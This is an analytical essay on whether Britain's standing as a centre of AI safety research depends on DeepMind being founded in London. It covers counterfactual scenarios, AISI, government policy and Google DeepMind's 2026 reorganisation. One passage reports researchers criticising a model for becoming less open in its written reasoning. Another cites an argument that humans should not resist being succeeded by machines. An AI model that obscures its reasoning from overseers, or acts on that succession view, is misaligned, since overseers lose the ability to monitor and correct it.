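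Another explanation is Britain's search for an international role after Brexit. Sunak didn't mention Brexit in any of the three speeches, but he spoke of the country's "historic role on the international stage" and hoped to host a global regulator. The European Union was writing its own AI law, and Britain, which no longer had a vote on it, could still lead by holding a summit. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, traces AISI's strong partnership with the American government to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing network of five English-speaking countries. Britain would belong to that network even without DeepMind.

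DeepMind probably influenced the choice of AI as the summit's subject. Britain could present itself as a leading power in AI, a claim that rested largely on DeepMind. On the evidence so far, ChatGPT drew ministers' attention to AI in 2023, and Sunak and his advisers decided to build an institute. DeepMind made that decision easier to justify and supplied some of the people, but nobody has shown that it asked for the institute or designed it.

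### Does closeness to DeepMind bias policy?

Critics point out that Hassabis was advising the government while running a company it might have to regulate. Ministers hope that AI companies will help a weak economy, and TIME argues that this gives ministers a reason not to antagonise the companies' leaders. Officials also learned from the row over model weights that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than winning the argument.

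British law on frontier AI has moved slowly. Sunak said in October 2023 that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Labour promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, then won the 2024 election, but by January 2025 had not brought them to Parliament. When a peer asked whether AISI would get binding powers, the minister replied in October 2025 that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That is very close to the government's position in March 2023, and AISI still has no binding powers.

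The government's reluctance to regulate AI is hard to attribute to DeepMind. In June 2023 Tech Monitor reported that all the major laboratories were pushing for some degree of regulation, so ministers who held back were not simply doing what the companies publicly asked, though the companies may have asked for something different in private. The closest recent case of divided loyalties involves Anthropic rather than DeepMind. Clifford took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

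A different complaint is that ministers relied too much on the companies' view of which dangers matter. Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* thought the government was concentrating on speculative catastrophes and neglecting harm that AI was already doing. Hassabis had signed a statement about extinction, and Sunak cited the same danger. But people at Oxford and Cambridge with no product to sell had been warning about extinction for years, so a minister could have reached the same priorities without listening to any company.

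AISI's leaders answer that they would have known nothing if they hadn't worked with the companies. Until 2023, only the developers could test their most advanced models before release, and they had a commercial reason to continue regardless of what they found. Leung thinks that a body representing the public has to make the important decisions about AI, and that only governments have the legitimacy to do so. Irving conceded to TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relations with the laboratories, and said this was "hard to avoid" in "a purely voluntary regime".

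His answer is a good defence of AISI's staff but not of ministers, who could change the regime. Burnham told MPs on 30 November 2026 that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. He said he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some had told him the government needed to intervene.

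## Would Britain's position have held had DeepMind been founded elsewhere?

"Founded elsewhere" can mean several things. The same three people might have started in California. London might have had an equally good laboratory whose founders thought fears about AGI were silly. Google might have moved the company to its headquarters when it bought it, or the founders might never have met. Britain would have lost something different in each case:

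| Alternative | Technical research in Britain | Strategic research | Government capacity | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same founders start in California in 2010 | Very little before 2022; now between half and nine-tenths of its real size | Almost unchanged | An institute, but perhaps a later and smaller one | Fairly sure about the years before 2022, less so about today |
| London gets an equally strong laboratory with unworried founders | Starts about six years later, then catches up | Almost unchanged | Possibly weaker than with no laboratory at all | Moderately |
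| Google moves the company to California in 2014 | Much the same as with a Californian founding | Almost unchanged | Much the same as with a Californian founding | Moderately |
| DeepMind never exists | Small, but California's is smaller too | The same ideas, with less money after 2014 | Depends on when something like ChatGPT appears | Hardly at all |

These are guesses, and the best way to check them is to see how much AI safety research developed in cities that had some of what London had.

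### The same founders in California

DeepMind could plausibly have ended up in California. Hassabis raised his first money there, and the Singularity Institute was based there. If Thiel had made moving a condition of his investment, the founders might well have gone.

DeepMind might not have grown into the same company in California. Many of its early recruits were Europeans whom Google and Facebook weren't pursuing, and Hassabis thinks London gave it four or five years without competition. In Silicon Valley, Google could have hired its researchers one at a time instead of buying the company.

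If DeepMind had been founded elsewhere, Britain would have had hardly any technical safety research before 2022. DeepMind's safety team probably had 16 to 26 people at the end of that year, and it had been recruiting for London only. The rest of the technical field in Britain was Conjecture, which had just opened, and a few people at universities. Leike would probably have moved from Oxford to California in 2016 instead of moving there in 2021. Orseau and Armstrong would have been eight time zones apart, so they might never have done their work on stop buttons.

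Berkeley suggests what Britain would have kept without DeepMind, because a community there was worried about AI before any local company was. Until 2015 that community did mostly mathematics and philosophy, as FHI did. In 2016 Stuart Russell, an English computer scientist who had taught at Berkeley for thirty years, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. He needed a donor and some willing students to start it, but not a company. Oxford or Cambridge could have done something similar, and Open Philanthropy gave FHI more than twice as much two years later.

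The comparison probably overstates how well Britain would have done. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, and his students could work at OpenAI or Google without leaving the area. No British professor of his standing had made safety a main subject by 2016. Without DeepMind, a British doctoral student who wanted to run experiments on AGI safety would have struggled to find a supervisor, and finding a job afterwards would have been even harder.

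The loss would be smaller today. If half of DeepMind's safety team works in London, Britain's main technical safety organisations have about 150 people, and removing only that team would leave 84 to 90% of them. But without a domestic laboratory, ministers might have been less ambitious and might have struggled to recruit someone like Geoffrey Irving. If AISI were also half its present size, about 80 people would remain, a little over half the total. Almost all the difference between these estimates comes from AISI, so if ministers would have built the same institute anyway, DeepMind's founding location matters rather little to technical research now, however much it mattered in 2018.

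Strategic research would have changed very little. FHI, effective altruism and their donors had origins separate from DeepMind's, though Dafoe might have stayed at Oxford for longer. When FHI, the oldest institute in the field, closed in 2024, GovAI, Forethought and CSER carried on. This is only partial evidence that British strategic research is robust, since FHI had spent nearly twenty years training some of the people who continued the work. Still, the research survived the loss of the institute that started it, so it could probably have done without DeepMind, which had not started it.

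Government capacity is harder to judge. Japan and Canada founded safety institutes without a frontier laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI access to their models although neither company is British. A country can therefore have an institute and test foreign models without a company like DeepMind. DeepMind gave Sunak a reason to say that Britain should lead. Without DeepMind, a British institute of some kind still seems very likely, because so many comparable countries have one. The chance that it would have been the first in the world and received £66 million a year seems at most 50%.

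### An equally strong laboratory with unworried founders

Suppose instead that London had a laboratory as good as DeepMind, but its founders did not take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Paris is the nearest real case. Facebook opened an AI laboratory there in 2015, under the overall leadership of Yann LeCun. The city had excellent mathematicians, and the French government wanted them to find jobs. In 2023, former researchers from Facebook and DeepMind founded Mistral there, and it became Europe's best-known maker of language models. But France had hardly any organisations working on catastrophic risk from AI until about 2024.

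Paris is an imperfect comparison because it lacked both founders worried about AI risk and philosophers like those at FHI, and there is no way to tell which absence mattered more. A London laboratory whose founders were not worried would still have been an hour from FHI in Oxford. Some of its staff would have read *Superintelligence* and gone to FHI seminars, and one or two might have persuaded their managers to support a small safety project, as Amodei and his colleagues did at Google Brain.

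Canada, where three cities were world leaders in machine learning, is a better test of whether that strength alone produces safety research. Geoffrey Hinton was in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio was in Montreal, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, was in Edmonton. Yet work on catastrophic risk started late in all three cities. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio redirected his research the same year. In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI without aims of its own.

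Individual researchers had worried about AI safety earlier. David Krueger was interested in it as a doctoral student in Montreal. He took a post at Cambridge in 2021 and returned to Montreal in 2024, by which time Bengio had taken up the subject.

The closest test case is Edmonton, where DeepMind opened its first research office outside Britain in 2017, with Sutton as one of its leaders. DeepMind closed the office in January 2023. The company's founders were worried about AI's risks, and the nearby university had few equals in DeepMind's speciality, but no safety centre grew up around the office. Sutton argues that people should prepare for machines to succeed them and shouldn't resist it. The comparison is limited because the office was small and DeepMind had put its safety team in London. But it suggests that a good laboratory doesn't produce safety research nearby unless somebody wants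 it to.

Montreal's later experience suggests that a city with strong machine learning can catch up after a late start in safety. Once Bengio cared about safety, he could find colleagues and students to work on it within months. After the Bletchley Park summit, the British government chose him to chair an international report on AI safety, and AISI supplied the staff. London would have been in a similar position with a laboratory where safety was not a concern. The city would not have produced "AI Safety Gridworlds" or its half of the work on human preferences, and would probably have begun technical safety work around 2022. By then it would have had thousands of machine-learning researchers for a new institute to hire. At least one of AISI's current research directors is such a recruit, having worked on inventing algorithms at DeepMind.

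Britain might have ranked the same on ETO's broad count of papers had DeepMind been founded elsewhere, since Canada produces as many per person without a DeepMind headquarters. The difference would show in the narrower field of catastrophic risk research.

The effect on government could have been worse than a delay. In November 2023, a couple of weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, France joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding rules on the most general AI models in the European Union's AI Act, partly to protect companies such as Mistral. France did set up a national institute for evaluating AI in 2025, but as a network of existing bodies. A British prime minister might have been harder to interest in the danger if the country's leading AI scientist had called it nonsense than if Britain had no leading AI scientist. Hassabis may have helped AI policy in 2023 mainly by not dismissing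 the danger.

France's case isn't decisive, because France was protecting a young company from a law that was about to pass, and Britain had no such law. Canada also has its own language-model developer, Cohere, whose chief executive has dismissed talk of extinction as a distraction, yet it founded an AI safety institute in 2024. But Canada gave the institute only C$50 million over five years, which is about £5.5 million a year, or a twelfth of what AISI gets. Without DeepMind, Britain might have spent roughly the same.

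### Google moves the company in 2014

In January 2014 DeepMind had about 50 employees, and its safety staff consisted of Legg and one part-time recruit. If Google had moved everyone to Mountain View at that point, the safety team that formed later would have formed there, and British technical research would have lost almost as much as if the company had started in California. Some of the 50 would have refused to go and might have strengthened UCL's computer science department or started companies, but few of them worked on safety.

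Google partly tested this alternative in April 2023, when it merged DeepMind, based in London, with Google Brain, based in Mountain View. The public introduction to Hassabis's *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023) presented the changes as a way to speed up progress and develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly." Researchers remained in London after the merger. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted in The Straits Times, reports that working on separate continents slowed decisions and annoyed people on both. The safety team grew quickly in the year after the merger, though by July 2026 it was recruiting for San Francisco as well as London.

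On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was giving up the title of chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the Gemini models. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, notes that Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and doesn't hold the title of chief executive. Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to Mountain View within the previous year. The Straits Times reports that Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important project on AI coding, had also made the move in that time.

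Four months earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that Hassabis liked London as a headquarters because it was not in America.

Nobody disputes that the person in charge of Gemini now works in California, but accounts differ on how much London lost. Three DeepMind engineers told the same reporter that power was moving to Mountain View, and one of them called the reshuffle a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" (Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Google denied this, and a spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy. Neither account is neutral, because the engineers were anonymous and unhappy and Google had reason to reassure its London staff.

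The reasons are also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*, gives Google's account, in which Hassabis had been drifting away from daily management for a year and preferred science, and a less flattering one about control. For London, the motive matters less than the sequence. Oversight of Gemini went to California with Kavukcuoglu, and the new titles came afterwards. A promise to stay in London does least to prevent this kind of gradual move, in which the office stays open but important decisions start to happen elsewhere.

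The change came in a year when Google's flagship model was months late and several well-known London researchers had left. David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, left to found a start-up, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, joined Anthropic with two colleagues. These researchers worked on capabilities or science. It is much less clear what has happened to the London safety staff, and the news so far is mixed.

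The largest change came in early September, when Google moved its AI Responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the lobbying and public policy division, as DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports. The team tests Gemini for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. Some members feared they would lose independence and access to the people building the models. Helen King, the vice-president in charge, said the team would keep its headcount, computing power and access to DeepMind, and could still publish, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026).

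Google had argued the opposite in April 2024, when it moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as Google's *Building for our AI future* put it. The people involved may not be the same, but if being close to the models was an advantage in 2024, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be one in 2026.

The AI Responsibility team is separate from the AGI safety and alignment team that grew out of Legg's early hires, and Google hasn't said how many of the 90 work in London. The alignment team has also had departures. Alex Turner resigned in June over the Pentagon contract, and *Pesquisador da DeepMind deixa equipe de segurança e alerta para riscos* (Fraga, 2026) reported in September that a researcher had left the safety team with a warning about the next five years. Two resignations in a summer from a team of 30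 to 50 could be ordinary turnover, given how much rivals are paying.

The alignment team still seems to be active. Six weeks after the leadership change, the DeepMind Institute opened with an essay by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, two senior safety researchers at the company, on keeping AI's written reasoning readable. They criticised OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in how openly it reasons and thought regulation might help, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times interview with Legg. Legg said in the interview that AI's capabilities must not get ahead of safety. But Dragan came to the company from a professorship at Berkeley, so even its safety leadership doesn't come only from London.

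The events of 2026 are a weak test of what would have happened in 2014, because safety researchers in London now have more places to work. A researcher who loses patience with Google can stay in the city and join AISI, Apollo or Anthropic. In 2014 the same person could have tried FHI, which had hired two technical researchers in its first nine years, but would otherwise have had to move abroad. London could probably absorb the loss of DeepMind's safety team today, though painfully, whereas in 2014 the team did not exist and there was nobody else to do its work.

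Being in London has also given DeepMind's staff some leverage they might have lacked in California. In May 2026 some of them launched a union drive in response to the Pentagon contract, the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier laboratory. Nolan reports that Google refused to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service. The drive hasn't changed the contract and may achieve nothing.

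### Why did other organisations choose London?

If other safety organisations came to London to hire DeepMind's staff, then taking DeepMind away would take them away as well.

OpenAI opened its first office outside the United States in London in 2023, citing the city's talent. Anthropic opened a London office the same year. Neither seems to have named DeepMind as an attraction, but companies have little reason to announce that they hope to hire a rival's researchers. Much of London's experienced talent in large-scale machine learning in 2023 had worked at DeepMind.

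In December 2024 OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich office and opened its own office in the city for them. This is better evidence of what draws OpenAI to a city than its announcement in London. If it was prepared to open an office for three people, London, with many hundreds of DeepMind researchers, must have been very attractive.

Hassabis makes a broader claim. He told Ahmed that the success of DeepMind and a few other companies had proved that ambitious technology businesses could work outside Silicon Valley. He thinks American investors and technology giants now understand this, and that this is why many of them have European head offices in London. He has an interest in saying so, and American companies were putting European offices in London long before 2010, for the language, the banks and the flights. But he is probably right about the AI laboratories. The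 clearest case is Microsoft, whose AI division, by then run by Mustafa Suleyman, opened a London hub in 2024 and put a former DeepMind researcher, Jordan Hoffmann, in charge.

The small organisations that work only on safety have different origins. Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, came from EleutherAI, an online group that built open language models. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo came from doctoral study in Germany. Apollo took desks at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office in Shoreditch that the safety community set up in 2023 and that also hosted training courses. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, moved to London from Berlin around 2020. GovAI moved there from Oxford in 2025, wanting better access to the field in general.

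None of these organisations began as a breakaway from DeepMind. They all needed colleagues, donors and recruits who already cared about AI safety, and London had effective altruists as well as a laboratory. American immigration rules probably helped too, since a German founder would need a visa to move to Berkeley, while European citizens could move to London without one until Brexit took full effect in 2021.

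DeepMind therefore explains much of why the large AI companies have offices in London, but less of why the small safety organisations do. The companies' offices contain some safety researchers, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many. It is quite possible that Anthropic now employs more safety researchers in London than Apollo does, in which case the indirect effect of DeepMind's location would be larger than the count of about 150 people suggests.

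### No DeepMind at all

The alternative in which Hassabis and Legg never meet is the hardest to assess. Both would presumably have continued in neuroscience at UCL for a while, and Legg would have kept worrying about the risks of AI.

Lugano's example suggests that AGI research and concern about its risks might not have been enough to produce a safety centre elsewhere. Legg wrote his doctorate at an AI institute in the Swiss city, alongside Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had been discussing self-improving machines since the 1980s. This was an unusual concentration of AGI theorists for a city of about 60,000 people, and Legg thought AGI might cause human extinction, but no safety centre developed there. Hutter moved to Canberra in 2006, and Legg moved to London.

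Lugano had no philosophers of existential risk, few donors interested in the subject and no large university, so the comparison can't show which of these Legg needed. Canberra is a slightly better test. Hutter's students at the Australian National University included Jan Leike, Tom Everitt and Tor Lattimore, and some of them were working on the safety of ideal agents as early as anyone. All three went to DeepMind, and Hutter followed in 2019. This small school of theorists, scattered between Switzerland and Australia, ended up in London because Legg, one of its members, had started a company there. Without the company, Leike might still have come to FHI for six months, but it is hard to see what would have brought the others.

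Britain would still have had some industrial AI research. Microsoft had run a laboratory in Cambridge since 1997. Oxford computer scientists founded two deep-learning companies, Dark Blue Labs and Vision Factory, which Google bought in October 2014 and merged into DeepMind. Apple and Twitter also bought British AI start-ups in the next two years. American companies would have found British talent without Hassabis. But they tended to buy small teams for particular products, and nothing suggests that any of them would have grown into a laboratory with a safety group.

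AI safety research in California would also have been different. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI largely because Google owned DeepMind, and without DeepMind Musk would have had much less to worry about. Altman might have gone ahead anyway, since Google would still have had Google Brain, Hinton and more computing power than anyone else. If OpenAI had started several years later, or not at all, Anthropic wouldn't exist in its present form, because former OpenAI staff founded it. The Bay Area would have been left with MIRI, Russell's centre at Berkeley and whatever safety work Google Brain did.

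"Second centre" is a rank, so Britain could have had less safety research than it has now and still held the same rank, or even a higher one. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, which would have made Oxford one of the largest centres of work on AGI risk in a world without OpenAI and Anthropic. Its main competitor would have been Berkeley. FHI would have had less money, though, because Musk's fear of DeepMind probably contributed to his early donations, and Open Philanthropy might have given less if AI had been advancing more slowly.

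Whether the government would have responded as it did depends on timing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about a month after Sunak became prime minister, and he left office in July 2024. If the absence of DeepMind and OpenAI had delayed a similar product by 20 months, the public alarm would have begun as Sunak was leaving. Google might have filled the gap sooner, since its researchers had published the design behind modern language models in 2017 and it had chatbots it was reluctant to release. A later prime minister might also have responded as Sunak did. Keir Starmer's government kept and funded AISI, but that doesn't show it would have come up with the idea itself, which is much harder than keeping an existing institute.

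Each step in this story is plausible, but the whole story is less likely than any one step. Suppose there is a 60% chance that OpenAI would not have started by 2016 without DeepMind and, in that case, a 70% chance that nothing like ChatGPT would have appeared before Sunak left office. The chance of both is then 42%, without considering what the next prime minister would have done.
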